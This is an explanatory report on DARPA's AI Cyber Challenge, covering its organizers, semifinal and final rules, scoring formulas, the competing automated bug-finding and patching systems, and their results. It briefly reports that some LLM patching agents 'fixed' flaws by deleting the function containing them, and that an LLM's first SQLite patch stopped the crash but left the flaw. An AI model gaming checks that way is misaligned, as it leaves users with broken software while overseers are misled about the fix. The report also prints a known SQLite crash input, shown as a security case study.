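# DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: the 2024 semifinal and the 2025 final

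## August 2023 to August 2024: the program, its leaders and the semifinal

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a two-year competition, run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), to build software that finds and repairs security flaws in other software without human help. The targets were open-source programs (ones whose code anyone may read and reuse) that banks, utilities and hospitals depend on. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) joined as a partner in March 2024. A semifinal in August 2024 cut the field to seven teams, and Team Atlanta, a group of universities and Samsung laboratories, won the final in August 2025.

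DARPA launched the contest in Las Vegas on August 9, 2023, with about $20 million in prize money and a top prize of $4 million, according to Roll Call's *Defense agency holds contest for AI tools to boost cybersecurity* (2023). Perri Adams, who created the program, based it on the idea that AI might prove "a revolutionary add-on to existing program analysis methods", according to CyberScoop's *DARPA competition shows promise of using AI to find and patch bugs*. Andrew Carney, who ran it after her, emphasized repair more. He told Federal News Network that automatic patching had lagged behind automatic discovery, and that a widely used open-source project may have nobody to work through a long list of newly found flaws.

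AIxCC's forerunner was DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016), in which autonomous systems attacked and repaired custom programs that they received only as compiled binaries. The Pittsburgh firm ForAllSecure won, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *DARPA Seeks Cyber Bots to Protect Networks*. AIxCC used the source code of real open-source projects and added large language models (LLMs). Team Atlanta's technical report, *ATLANTIS* (2025), presents this change as a step from proof of concept to practical use.

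### From a crash to a patch

Each team entered a cyber reasoning system (CRS), a program that finds, proves and patches software vulnerabilities with no human intervention. To find vulnerabilities, these systems rely heavily on fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to see which make it fail. A small program called a harness feeds the inputs into one part of the software. A sanitizer checks for forbidden behavior, such as reading memory outside a buffer, to determine whether a failure counts as a flaw. An input that reproducibly triggers the flaw, for example by crashing the program, is a proof of vulnerability (PoV). Once it has a PoV, the CRS writes a patch, a code change meant to remove the flaw and keep the program working. It then rebuilds the software, tries the PoV again and runs the project's tests.

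One bug from the semifinal was in SQLite3, a database engine. SQLite3 lets a user create a table for text search and set options for it, each written as a name followed by a value. The code reads the list of options two entries at a time, a name and then its value, without checking that the second entry exists. The command `CREATE VIRTUAL TABLE t USING fts5(s, tokenize='trigram case_sensitive');` names an option but leaves out its value, so SQLite3 reads one entry past the end of the list, gets a null pointer and crashes when it tries to follow it. A fuzzer that mutates valid commands could find this bug by deleting a single character, and the shortened command would then be the PoV.

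Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* describes how the team first asked an LLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for a repair with a plain prompt. The LLM proposed checking whether the value was an empty pointer, which stops the crash but still lets the code read past the end of the list. The team's CRS, Atlantis, wrote a patch that checks the position before reading it and returns an error if nothing is there. Building the software, generating the patch, retrying and validating took about 15 minutes. SQLite's maintainer shortened the loop and treated a leftover name as an error, then replaced this with a simpler check that the number of entries is even. Researchers call a patch semantically incorrect when it passes the automatic tests but does not properly fix the flaw, or changes the program's intended behavior. The LLM's first attempt shows how easily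 that can happen, since rerunning the PoV would not have revealed the remaining flaw.

The SQLite3 bug was a real-world vulnerability, meaning that it was previously unknown and present in the original software. Almost all the other flaws measured in the semifinal were synthetic. The organizers had inserted them into copies of real software for the competitors to find, so they could check each system's findings against a known list and measure them against a known total.

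### Who ran the program

Adams joined DARPA's Information Innovation Office as a program manager in June 2022, according to a speaker profile, DARPA's *Ms. Perri Adams*. She created AIxCC there and later became special assistant to the agency's director, according to her staff page, DARPA's *Perri Adams*. The agency's public notices don't give the date when Carney took over the program. Adams was still program manager on October 20, 2023, when she appeared in the podcast episode DARPA's *CTF, Code, and Critical Infrastructure* (2023). By July 17, 2024, DARPA (2024) was naming Carney as program manager and Adams as special assistant. Adams and Carney announced the semifinal winners together, and CyberScoop still described her that week as the official who had overseen the contest. She has since left the agency, and Ringzer0's *Advisory Board // Perri Adams* lists her as a former special assistant.

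Carney came to the job through ARPA-H, which he joined in July 2023 from the bank HSBC, where he was a principal researcher in the Cybersecurity Science and Analytics group, according to ARPA-H's *Andrew Carney*. Before HSBC, he worked at DARPA as a technical advisor and contractor, supporting research on reverse engineering, program analysis and automated program repair, which is close to what AIxCC entrants later had to do. Both Adams and Carney had also organized Capture the Flag events, the hacking competitions from which several of the teams drew their members. During AIxCC, Carney was a program manager at both agencies. His latest confirmed post is at ARPA-H, whose site listed him in January 2026 as program manager for Resilient Systems.

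The leadership above him changed between the two rounds. Stefanie Tompkins directed DARPA and Renee Wegrzyn directed ARPA-H when the agencies began working together. By the final, Stephen Winchell was DARPA's director and Jason Roos was ARPA-H's acting director. *AIxCC* (2025), a DARPA podcast episode on the results, identifies Kathleen Fisher as head of the agency's Information Innovation Office and Jennifer Roberts as head of ARPA-H's Resilient Systems Office.

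ARPA-H contributed health care expertise and $20 million for prizes and for moving the resulting tools into medical devices and hospital systems (DARPA, 2024). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI offered technology and advice. According to DARPA, AI companies each gave every semifinal team $5,000 in model credits, and three of them each put up $350,000 for the final. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a project of the Linux Foundation, advised on the design of realistic challenges. Diecks (2024), in *AIxCC Semifinals at DEF CON Showcase AI's Potential*, adds that OpenSSF would also act as liaison with the projects' maintainers for the final. The security company Kudu Dynamics coordinated the disclosure of the real bugs found in the final. Six of its staff are co-authors of *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the main retrospective on the competition. Other co-authors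 come from institutions behind finalist teams, so the retrospective is well informed but not independent.

### The rules of the semifinal

Small businesses could apply for a funded track, and everyone else could register for an open track until April 30, 2024. In March 2024, DARPA awarded seven companies $1 million each after government judges had scored their proposals (DARPA, 2024). Four of the seven funded teams (Shellphish, Trail of Bits, Lacrosse and 42-b3yond-6ug) reached the final. Team Atlanta, a future winner, recalled that the security firm Zellic had left the team to apply for the funded track, for which Georgia Tech and Samsung were ineligible.

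The organizers built challenges from five projects: the Linux kernel, the automation server Jenkins, the web server Nginx, SQLite3, and Apache Tika, which parses many kinds of file. They copied each project, continued its development artificially and inserted flaws in the new changes. A CRS had four hours per project, three moderately sized computers and $100 of LLM credit, according to Theori's *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024). Theori calculated that reading the whole Linux kernel once with the cheapest available model would cost about $130, so a CRS had to choose which code to show the model. The semifinal allowed only models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025), so teams could not use their own. Team Atlanta had spent part of its preparation fine-tuning models for source code.

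To score points for finding a vulnerability, a CRS had to submit an input that triggered it, the code change that introduced it, and the type of sanitizer that should fire. A patch had to compile and pass two sets of functional tests, one of which the organizers kept private. One of Team Atlanta's patches stopped the crash and passed every test the team could see, but failed the private tests. Trail of Bits estimated that patches earned roughly three times as many points as finds. To qualify, a team had to find more than one vulnerability, in more than one class of weakness, according to the AIxCC results dashboard.

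Opinions differed on whether the PoV should have carried so much weight. It was meant to keep out false alarms, since an LLM can describe a convincing bug that does not exist, whereas a crash is unambiguous. Theori's analysts liked the requirement for that reason. Team Atlanta objected that spotting a bug and triggering it are different problems, and that the second favors fuzzers over LLMs. The organizers' sample flaw in the Linux kernel supports this objection. The kernel reserved memory for an encryption key based on one number in an incoming message, then copied in the number of bytes given by another, without comparing the two. A human researcher originally found the flaw by auditing the source code, but triggering it requires setting up an obscure network protocol and then crafting the length field exactly. Team Atlanta had expected a contest in reading code, and it turned back toward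 fuzzing once it became clear what a PoV meant.

### What the systems found

DARPA presented the results at DEF CON 32, the hacker conference in Las Vegas, on August 11, 2024. DARPA (2024) reported that the systems had together found 22 synthetic vulnerabilities and patched 15 of them, 11 in C code and four in Java. The announcement did not include the total number planted. A year later, Carney's slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* showed that the organizers had planted 59, so the systems had found 37% and patched 25%, in an average of two hours per patch.

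These percentages are for the field as a whole. A flaw counts as found if any system found it, so no single CRS can have found more than 37%. DARPA's announcement included no scores for individual teams. Carney said that the systems had found flaws in all five projects and patched flaws in four. Team Atlanta, which had put most of its engineering into the Linux kernel, had the impression that no CRS had worked properly on it. By DARPA's count, at least one system must have found a flaw there, but it is plausible that the systems generally struggled with the kernel. The team estimated that the kernel had 20 million lines of code and Tika about 200,000, yet the systems had four hours for each.

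Team Atlanta scored no points for the SQLite3 bug, because only planted flaws counted. The organizers posted the bug to SQLite's public forum on August 6, three days before the semifinal event opened, so at least some of the systems had already run by then. SQLite's maintainer changed the code the same day, and the fix reached users in version 3.46.1. The forum post, *Crash in FTS5 Module* (AIxCC Reporting, 2024), did not name the finder. Wheeler (2024), who worked for OpenSSF and supported the competition, identified Team Atlanta in *AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) semi-final results from DEF CON 32 (2024)*. The bug was a minor security problem, and the team conceded that human researchers might think it trivial. But Google Project Zero (2024) credited it with inspiring the decision to test SQLite with Google's own AI agent, Big Sleep, which then found an exploitable memory flaw there.

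How many teams took part depends on which stage one counts:

- **90 or 91** is the number of teams that came forward. Carney spoke of 91 teams arriving "to potentially compete", and The Record's *DARPA awards $14 million to semifinal winners of AI code review competition* has more than 90 shrinking to 39 before the semifinal. CyberScoop credited the 22 finds to "90 competitors", which confuses the sign-ups with the field.
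- **39** is the number of teams in the semifinal itself. The Record and Trail of Bits both give it.
- **"Nearly 40"** is DARPA's count of the systems that it received and tested, and looks like the same 39 in round terms.
- **42** is the number of entrants according to Zhang and colleagues. It does not fit the others. Perhaps it includes a few teams that entered but whose systems never ran, though that is a guess.

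The seven teams that went through each received $2 million:

| Finalist | Who they were |
|---|---|
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Six universities, led by Northwestern |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | A team led by Texas A&M University |
| Lacrosse | The company Smart Information Flow Technologies (SIFT) |
| Shellphish | Arizona State University, UC Santa Barbara and Purdue |
| Team Atlanta | Georgia Tech and its research institute, two Samsung research units, and the Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH |
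| Theori | A security company with staff in the US and South Korea |
| Trail of Bits | A US security company |

The university teams could be large. Shellphish had 25 people, according to Arizona State University. Theori assigned only two employees to its semifinal system, yet claimed first place overall. That claim is based on a public board that showed which team was first to find or patch each flaw. Trail of Bits, which also did well on the board, pointed out that it gave only partial information, and DARPA listed the finalists alphabetically rather than by rank.

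To take the prize money and enter the final, a team had to agree to release its CRS afterwards under an approved open-source license. DARPA put the program's total prizes at $29.5 million, which matches the sum of the $7 million for small businesses, the $14 million for the semifinal and the $8.5 million set aside for the final.

### Two faults in the design

A patch counted only if the same team had also produced a PoV for the flaw. Zhang and colleagues list this rule as a mistake because it penalized systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery, although the contest's declared purpose was to advance repair. The rule also makes the semifinal's 25% patch rate a poor measure of patching skill, because no system triggered 37 of the 59 planted flaws, so no team could earn credit for fixing them. Of the 22 flaws that at least one system triggered, the field patched 15, or 68%. In the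 final, the organizers tested each patch against the PoVs of all teams.

The other fault was that getting a CRS to run on each code base took so much work. The organizers supplied a small script for each project that could build it, run its tests and feed it an input, but the harness format underneath kept changing during the spring of 2024. Team Atlanta recounts that in April the Linux kernel came with a custom harness, which turned a block of bytes into system calls. In May a practice project came with a shell script instead. In June the organizers settled on the formats of two existing fuzzers, libFuzzer for ordinary C programs and Jazzer for Java, while the kernel kept its own. The team had by then written LLM components to work out how an unfamiliar project compiles and runs, and the June decision made many of them unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues also found that adapting to each repository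 took significant engineering. For the final, the organizers adopted the build format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source projects.

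## August 2024 to July 2025: the rules of the final and the systems built for it

The seven finalists had most of a year to rebuild their systems. The final consisted of three unscored exhibition rounds for practice and one scored round, which opened on June 26, 2025, and lasted about 143 hours. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), each team lost access to its cloud account when a round opened and could not restart a crashed program or correct a setting until the round ended. Each team's CRS could reach only the contest's servers, approved commercial LLMs and whatever it needed to build the software under test.

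Budgets grew and deadlines shrank from round to round, according to the figures in *ATLANTIS* and, for the final's 53 challenges, Zhang and colleagues:

| Round | Opened (2025) | LLM credit | Cloud computing | Challenges | Time per delta scan | Time per full scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhibition 1 | April 1 | $10,000 | $20,000 | 2 | 48 hours | none held |
| Exhibition 2 | May 6 | $10,000 | $20,000 | 15 | 8 hours | 24 hours |
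| Exhibition 3 | June 5 | $30,000 | $50,000 | 30 | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| Scored final | June 26 | $50,000 | $85,000 | 53 | 6 hours | 12 hours |

The final's LLM credit worked out to about $940 per challenge, compared with $100 per project in the semifinal. Spending did not affect the score, but a team that used up either budget got no points for anything it submitted afterwards. Teams could also now use their own models if the organizers approved them a week ahead and the team published the weights.

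The practice rounds exposed the kind of fault that a locked system cannot recover from. Trail of Bits' CRS, Buttercup, did best in the first exhibition round. Trail of Bits' *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025) reports that a problem with the length of a filename stopped it after three challenges in the second round. When the engineers later replayed that round, Buttercup got through every challenge.

Team Atlanta found its worst bug hours before the final deadline. Its patcher skipped any file with "fuzz" in its path, to avoid editing the test harnesses, and the organizers' practice projects had names beginning with "ossfuzz". Team Atlanta fixed the line and later learned that none of the projects in the final had such a name.

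### Full scans, delta scans, SARIF reports and bundles

A challenge project is a version of a real code base, or a change to it, that the CRS must analyze. The final had 53, of which 48 counted for points. The other five were unscored research challenges that came without harnesses, so a CRS had to write its own. Zhang and colleagues report that the 48 scored challenges came from 24 code bases, 14 in C and 10 in Java. The smallest was libexif, which reads the metadata in photographs and has about 16,000 lines of code. The largest was the network analyzer Wireshark, with 4.9 million. *ATLANTIS* gives a total of 55 challenges instead of 53, and neither document explains the difference.

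Zhang and colleagues counted 63 known flaws in the scored challenges, though DARPA put the number inserted at 70. The organizers wrote most of them by hand, modeling them on old bugs, so that an LLM could not recall the answer from its training data. Unlike in the semifinal, real-world vulnerabilities also earned points. In some challenges the organizers planted no flaws, so only a real-world one could score.

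In each of the 16 full scans, the CRS searched a whole code base, as a developer might before a release. Each of the 32 delta scans came with a change to the code, and only flaws that the change introduced or exposed counted. The faulty code could be outside the change itself. For example, a change to a configuration setting might switch on an old, broken feature that no input could reach before. A flaw counted if the PoV crashed the new version but not the old one.

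Developers also receive warnings from static analysis tools, which examine code without running it and raise many false alarms. The organizers imitated this by sending out 13 warnings during the round in SARIF, a standard format for such reports. Each warning named a place in the code and a type of flaw, and the CRS had to judge whether the flaw was there and give a reason. Eight of the 13 warnings were valid.

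Finally, a CRS could submit a bundle, which linked at least two of three items (a PoV, a patch and a SARIF report) as concerning the same flaw. A maintainer who receives these items separately has to work out whether they belong together, so the organizers based a bundle's score on how much of that effort it would save if correct or waste if wrong.

### How the scoring worked

A PoV was worth 2 points, a patch 6 and a correct SARIF verdict 1. The organizers multiplied each by a factor that fell steadily with time:

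time factor = 0.5 + remaining time / (2 × total time)

An instant submission therefore earned full points, and one at the deadline earned half. For a SARIF verdict, time was counted from when the report was sent out.

A correct bundle of a PoV and a patch added half of their combined score. Linking a SARIF report to the PoV added 1 point and linking it to the patch added 2, so a complete bundle could reach 7 points. If any link was wrong, the organizers subtracted the bundle's value. Teams could revise bundles freely until the deadline, with no time penalty beyond the one built into the PoV and patch scores.

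The accuracy multiplier then scaled the total for each challenge:

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)^4

Here r is the share of a team's submissions on that challenge that were accurate, leaving aside those that the organizers treated as neutral.

Suppose a CRS finds a flaw in a 12-hour full scan and submits the PoV at hour 3. Nine hours remain, so the time factor is 0.5 + 9/24 = 0.875 and the PoV earns 1.75 points. A patch at hour 6 has a factor of 0.75 and earns 4.5 points. A correct bundle of the two adds half of their combined 6.25 points, or 3.125, for a total of 9.375. If half of the team's submissions on the challenge are wrong, the multiplier is 1 − 0.5^4 = 0.9375, and the total falls to 8.79. A wrong bundle would lower the score far more, because the 3.125 points would be subtracted instead of added, leaving 3.125 before the multiplier.

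The multiplier was lenient until accuracy got quite low. A team that was right 90% of the time kept 99.99% of its points. At 40% it kept 87%, and at 20% only 59%. PoVs that did not reproduce lowered accuracy, as did patches that were redundant or stopped no PoV. Duplicate PoVs had no effect on accuracy, because extra PoVs are useful for testing patches. Patches that failed the functional tests also had no effect. The organizers reasoned that the CRS might not have had those tests, and that a project's own test system would catch the problem.

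A single flaw can have many triggers, and a patch may block only some of them. The organizers therefore tested each patch against every PoV for the flaw, from all seven teams and from their own collection. People also reviewed the patches after the round. A team no longer needed its own PoV to submit a patch, but another team's PoV could now make that patch fail. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, a comparison of the seven systems based on interviews, Buttercup's designers planned for this and had it submit PoVs that might defeat rival patches.

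When several patches overlapped, the organizers credited the smallest set that fixed all the flaws, and preferred a narrow patch to a broad one. They counted the rest as inaccurate. So a CRS had to work out which of its crashes shared a cause, or fixing the same flaw twice would lower its score.

### Atlantis

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, had more parts and more people behind it than the other two prizewinners' systems. Its technical report has 46 authors. Taesoo Kim of Georgia Tech led the team, and its members from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research, KAIST and POSTECH divided the work by task, with groups for C, Java, code in either language, patching and SARIF reports. KAIST and POSTECH seem to have done much of the patching work. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes that part of Atlantis, and eight of the paper's 14 authors list one of those two universities. The other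 six include two Georgia Tech researchers, one of them Taesoo Kim, and two employees of Samsung companies.

Atlantis started a separate manager program for each challenge as it arrived, so that a failure on one challenge would not stop the others. The manager built the software, set aside a share of the remaining budget and launched two bug-finding systems. One handled both C and Java, and the other was specific to one of those languages.

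Team Atlanta deliberately made these systems different. Atlantis-C heavily modified the target during compilation, which gives a fuzzer more information about the program's behavior but can break the build. It ran several fuzzers in parallel and passed useful inputs between them. Atlantis-Java looked for calls to dangerous functions, such as those that assemble a database query, and steered its fuzzing toward them. Atlantis-Multilang left the build alone and relied more on LLMs, for instance to read a harness and infer its input format. If an unusual build stopped one of the specialized systems from working, Atlantis-Multilang would probably still run.

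Each crash went back to the manager, which reproduced it in a copy of the organizers' environment. In a delta scan, the manager also checked that the old version did not crash. It then discarded duplicate crashes by comparing stack traces, the lists of functions that were active when the program failed. It submitted new PoVs at once and passed them to be patched.

The patcher had eight agents, which are LLM programs that choose their own next steps and use tools such as code search. The team designed six and took the other two, Aider and SWE-agent, from open-source projects. Several workers ran at once, each trying its agents in a fixed order, and the patcher used the first patch that passed the checks. During development, Kim and colleagues had noticed that some fast agents tended to "fix" a flaw by deleting the function that contained it, so they put the more careful agents first. They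 also spread the workers across LLM suppliers so that one company's rate limit would not stall them all.

Atlantis also used finished patches to sort crashes. If an existing patch stopped a new crash, that crash probably had the same cause as an earlier one and needed no patch of its own. If a new patch also stopped the crashes an older patch had stopped, it replaced the older one. Atlantis was the only CRS in the final to run a model its team had fine-tuned, a version of Meta's Llama trained to pick out the code that a patching agent needs to read.

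Atlantis could write patches without a PoV, but the team switched this off to protect its accuracy. The team was similarly cautious about SARIF reports. Atlantis marked a report as valid only if it matched one of the system's own PoVs, and otherwise submitted no assessment, so it could never earn points for identifying a false alarm.

### Buttercup

Trail of Bits had a team of about ten engineers. Michael Brown led the team and was Buttercup's lead designer. Ian Smith co-designed the system and led the work on vulnerability discovery. The team kept the broad plan of its semifinal entry but rewrote nearly all of the code, mainly to make it more robust and easier to scale. In his slides, Brown advises using whichever technique suits each part of the problem, and not expecting LLMs "to do things they aren't good at".

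Discovery began with ordinary fuzzing. Many small programs picked harnesses from the active challenges, ran libFuzzer or Jazzer on them for a short time and merged the useful inputs into a shared collection. LLMs added inputs to the same collection through three tasks. In the first, the LLM wrote starting inputs for a harness, and in the second, it targeted functions that the fuzzers had barely reached. In the third, which was more expensive, it looked for a flaw, formed a hypothesis about it and tested inputs until one caused a crash. In each task the LLM wrote a short Python program to generate the inputs, which is easier than writing a binary file byte by byte.

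Before patching, Buttercup grouped crashes with similar stack traces. Its patcher then used separate LLM agents to find the cause, plan a repair, write it and diagnose any failure. Ordinary code decided which agent ran next, except after an error, when an LLM chose how to recover. Buttercup answered the agents' queries about the program from an index of its functions and types. The patcher had fewer than 6,000 lines of Python. Like Atlantis, Buttercup never submitted a patch without a PoV.

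Brown's team avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it believed a mid-priced model was good enough once the problem was broken into small pieces. Buttercup's three most-used models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1, according to the organizers' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. Atlantis relied most on o4-mini, GPT-4o and o3. Buttercup's models processed 12.8 billion tokens (word fragments) of input, about three times as many as Atlantis's.

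### RoboDuck

Theori's team combined AI researchers and security professionals. Tyler Nighswander, who represented the team on DARPA's podcast, had been on the team that won the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016. Despite that background in older methods, Theori built RoboDuck around LLMs and kept fuzzing as a backup. The team expected the system to improve as the models did, without extra work.

RoboDuck started from suspected bugs instead of crashes. The suspected bugs came from Infer, a static analysis tool for C and Java that RoboDuck used only on C, and from LLMs that read the code one function at a time or in large blocks. In a delta scan, agents read the code change. Fuzzing also found some crashes, which an agent wrote up as bug reports.

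Nearly all of these suspicions were wrong. Theori (2025) estimates that about 99.9% of Infer's reports were false alarms. RoboDuck filtered reports in two stages. First, an LLM answered "likely" or "unlikely" for each report, and RoboDuck used the probability the model gave to each word as a score. This cost about a tenth of a cent per report. An agent then investigated at most the top-scoring fifth, at about 50 cents each. For 10,000 reports, the two stages would cost roughly $1,000, compared with $5,000 for sending every report to the agent. However, the agent would never investigate a real bug that scored poorly in the first stage.

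RoboDuck sent surviving reports to two places at once. One was a set of agents that tried to trigger the bug. An agent first wrote a function that turned meaningful values, such as a username and password, into the bytes the harness expected. RoboDuck reused this function for every later attempt on the same harness. Three LLMs then worked on the PoV in parallel until one produced a crash. Their failed inputs went to the fuzzers, which sometimes found the crash first.

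Meanwhile, other agents wrote a patch. If a PoV turned up later, RoboDuck ran it against the patched program and started again if the program still crashed. If none turned up, RoboDuck could submit the patch anyway after waiting at least 45 minutes. According to Trail of Bits, Theori allowed up to two such speculative patches for each one that a PoV had confirmed.

The scoring formula makes this a reasonable gamble. Suppose a team submits the PoV, patch and bundle from the worked example, all correct, and adds two speculative patches that both fail. Three of its five submissions are then accurate, the multiplier is 0.974, and the team loses 0.24 points. One correct guess would have earned at least 3 points, so on these numbers guessing is worthwhile if about one pair in 12 contains a good patch. But each additional wrong guess on the same challenge loses more points than the last, and a team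 has more points to lose in a challenge with many flaws.

Zhang and colleagues examined the code of all seven systems and found LLM agents for writing PoVs in five of them, including Atlantis and Buttercup. Theori therefore overstated the difference when it said no other team had chosen to have LLMs write PoVs directly. RoboDuck was more unusual in organizing everything around the suspected bug, which let it start on a repair before anything had crashed.

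### The other four systems

FuzzingBrain, from the Texas A&M team, had 23 LLM strategies, each in its own simple script, and AI tools wrote over 90% of its code. Shellphish's Artiphishell was the most elaborate of the seven, with 53 components, including one that used LLMs to write and refine grammars for complicated input formats. BugBuster, from 42-b3yond-6ug, found bugs with conventional fuzzing and program analysis and used LLMs for supporting tasks such as writing starting inputs. It also tried to fix several crashes with one patch. Lacrosse updated a CRS that was almost ten years old and used a task distributor written in Lisp to coordinate its fuzzers and LLMs. For patches, it used expensive models only after cheaper ones had failed.

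## August 2025: who won, by how much and why

DARPA announced the results on August 8, 2025, at DEF CON 33 in Las Vegas. Team Atlanta won $4 million, Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million. These awards brought total prizes to the $29.5 million that DARPA had promised. Woeste's retrospective on OpenSSF's website, *Hack to the Future*, gives a total of $30.5 million. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million at the final for teams that put their systems to use in critical infrastructure, but that would make $30.9 million, so the source of the $30.5 million figure is unclear.

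Counting its small-business award, Trail of Bits earned $6 million in prizes over the two years, the same as Team Atlanta.

### What the field found and fixed

The seven systems together found 54 synthetic vulnerabilities and patched 43 of them, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the ceremony, the organizers believed they had planted 70, so Carney's slides gave success rates of 77% for finding and 61% for patching. The organizers later counted 63, which raised the rates to 86% and 68%. By then CyberScoop and Axios had reported the old rates, and DARPA's own podcast on the results also uses 70.

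The corrected announcement mistakenly describes the 68% patched as a share "of the vulnerabilities identified". The systems patched 43 flaws, which is 68% of the 63 planted and 80% of the 54 they found.

Most of the gain in patching since the semifinal came from finding more flaws to patch. The systems patched 68% of all planted flaws in the final, up from 25%, but the share of found flaws that they patched rose only from 68% to 80%. The systems also had far more money and time in the final, and different flaws to look for.

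No single system matched the teams' combined results. In the submission counts that Zhang and colleagues published, Team Atlanta had 43 accurate PoVs and 31 accurate patches, both the most of any team. Trail of Bits had 28 and 19. These counts include some real-world vulnerabilities, so even the best system found fewer than 43 of the 63 planted flaws.

DARPA also advertised that the systems had analyzed 54 million lines of code. That figure seems to count the same code many times. The 24 code bases in the scored challenges add up to fewer than 10 million lines, but seven challenges used versions of Wireshark, with 4.9 million lines each.

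### What a patch cost

The average time to patch was 45 minutes, down from two hours in the semifinal. Neither DARPA's announcement nor Carney's slides specify whether this was measured from when a challenge arrived or from when the system found the flaw.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 "per competition task". Carney's slides define this as the cost per "task success", meaning a PoV, a patch, a SARIF verdict or a bundle, rather than per challenge attempted. The seven teams spent $359,000 in all, including $82,000 on LLMs. The total works out to almost $1,000 per team for each of the 53 challenges.

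Even as a cost per success, $152 is hard to reproduce. That figure would require about 2,360 successes, but the accuracy figures in Zhang and colleagues give only about 430 correct submissions, not counting duplicates. Carney's total probably includes duplicate PoVs, since Lacrosse alone generated more than 1,200 for a single flaw. Without duplicates, the cost would be about $830 per success.

DARPA compared the $152 with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay people for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. A fairer comparison would use the cost per accurate patch, which was about $3,300 for Team Atlanta and about $1,600 for Theori. Those figures cover only computing and LLMs, not two years of engineers' time.

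### The scores

Zhang and colleagues give this breakdown of the points. The category scores already include the accuracy penalties, which the last column lists separately.

| Team | Final score | PoVs | Patches | SARIF | Bundles | Lost to penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 0.4 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 0.6 |
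| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 16.3 |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 13.5 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 0.1 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 0.3 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 1.1 |

Team Atlanta beat Trail of Bits by 173 points, with about 70 of those from patches and about 70 from bundles. The bundle points were largely a second reward for patching, because a correct bundle added half the value of the PoV and patch in it. The teams rarely linked the wrong items. They got 91 of their 99 bundles right, and seven of the eight failures were due to bad patches.

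The effect of patching is clearest for 42-b3yond-6ug. Its CRS had 41 accurate PoVs, second only to Team Atlanta, but a bug in the code that submitted its patches left it with only three accurate patches, and it finished sixth.

### Two of the top three systems stopped early

The organizers released the challenges in seven phases. Team Atlanta was already ahead late in the second phase, but it built most of its lead after its closest rivals had stopped scoring. Trail of Bits' Buttercup scored nothing after the third phase and Theori's RoboDuck scored nothing after the fourth, and the organizers' logs record no further activity from either.

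The cause was probably Wireshark, which was introduced as a full scan in the third phase. It has 47 harnesses of about 455 megabytes each, so one compiled copy takes about 21 gigabytes, and a CRS may need many copies to try different sanitizers and patches. Zhang and colleagues report that Wireshark's builds could exhaust a system's disk space or memory. They also warn that the logs are too incomplete to explain most individual failures, so this explanation is unproven.

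A system that failed on Wireshark missed many points, because the program contained 12 of the 63 planted flaws, six in the full scan and six in delta scans in the last phase. The organizers had intended these flaws mainly to test patching and the sorting of duplicate crashes, so an ordinary fuzzer could find most of them. A system that was still running could collect those points without especially clever techniques.

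Team Atlanta had made robustness its first priority, but Atlantis was unavailable for both challenges based on Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files. Those challenges contained seven planted flaws. Lacrosse had the worst failure. Its CRS ran out of resources and crashed after producing those 1,200 PoVs.

Scores on the Java challenges are a better guide to what the systems could do, because all but one of the Java flaws came in the first two phases, when most systems were still working. Theori earned the most points for Java PoVs, with 31.6 to Team Atlanta's 27.0 and Trail of Bits' 21.3. Team Atlanta led in total Java points with 122.1, followed by Theori with 106.3 and Trail of Bits with 63.8. So Theori's approach of starting from suspected bugs seems to have worked well, at least on Java.

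The early stops also distort comparisons of efficiency. Trail of Bits (2025) calculated that it spent $181 per point, compared with $263 for Team Atlanta and $151 for Theori, and presented its own figure as remarkably efficient. But a system stops using its budget when it stops working. Team Atlanta used 87% of its computing budget, while Trail of Bits and Theori each used less than a quarter.

### How Theori lost second place

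Before accuracy penalties, Theori led Trail of Bits 227 points to 220. Theori lost 16.3 points to penalties and Trail of Bits lost only 0.6, so Theori finished 8.7 points behind and won $1.5 million less.

Only 20 of the 63 patches that counted toward Theori's accuracy were correct, as were 34 of its 55 PoVs. Team Atlanta applied the scoring formula to Theori's overall accuracy of 44% and got a multiplier of 0.904, which would mean a loss of almost 10%. But Theori lost about 7%, because the organizers applied the multiplier to each challenge separately and most of the wrong patches were for one or two challenges.

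Zhang and colleagues suspect that Theori incurred penalties because its system, RoboDuck, wrote many patches in parallel without checking well enough for duplicates. RoboDuck also submitted patches without a PoV, but this may not have hurt its score overall. Team Atlanta credits Theori with three correct patches of that kind. If all three scored, they earned 9 to 18 points, about as much as all of Theori's penalties combined.

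### How simple tools did on the same flaws

Zhang and colleagues tried basic tools on all 63 flaws to judge how difficult they were, since a high success rate means less if the flaws were easy. Their paper first appeared in February 2026, and a revised version followed at the USENIX Security conference in August. Team Atlanta's leader, Taesoo Kim, is a co-author, as are researchers from Texas A&M, SIFT and Kudu Dynamics.

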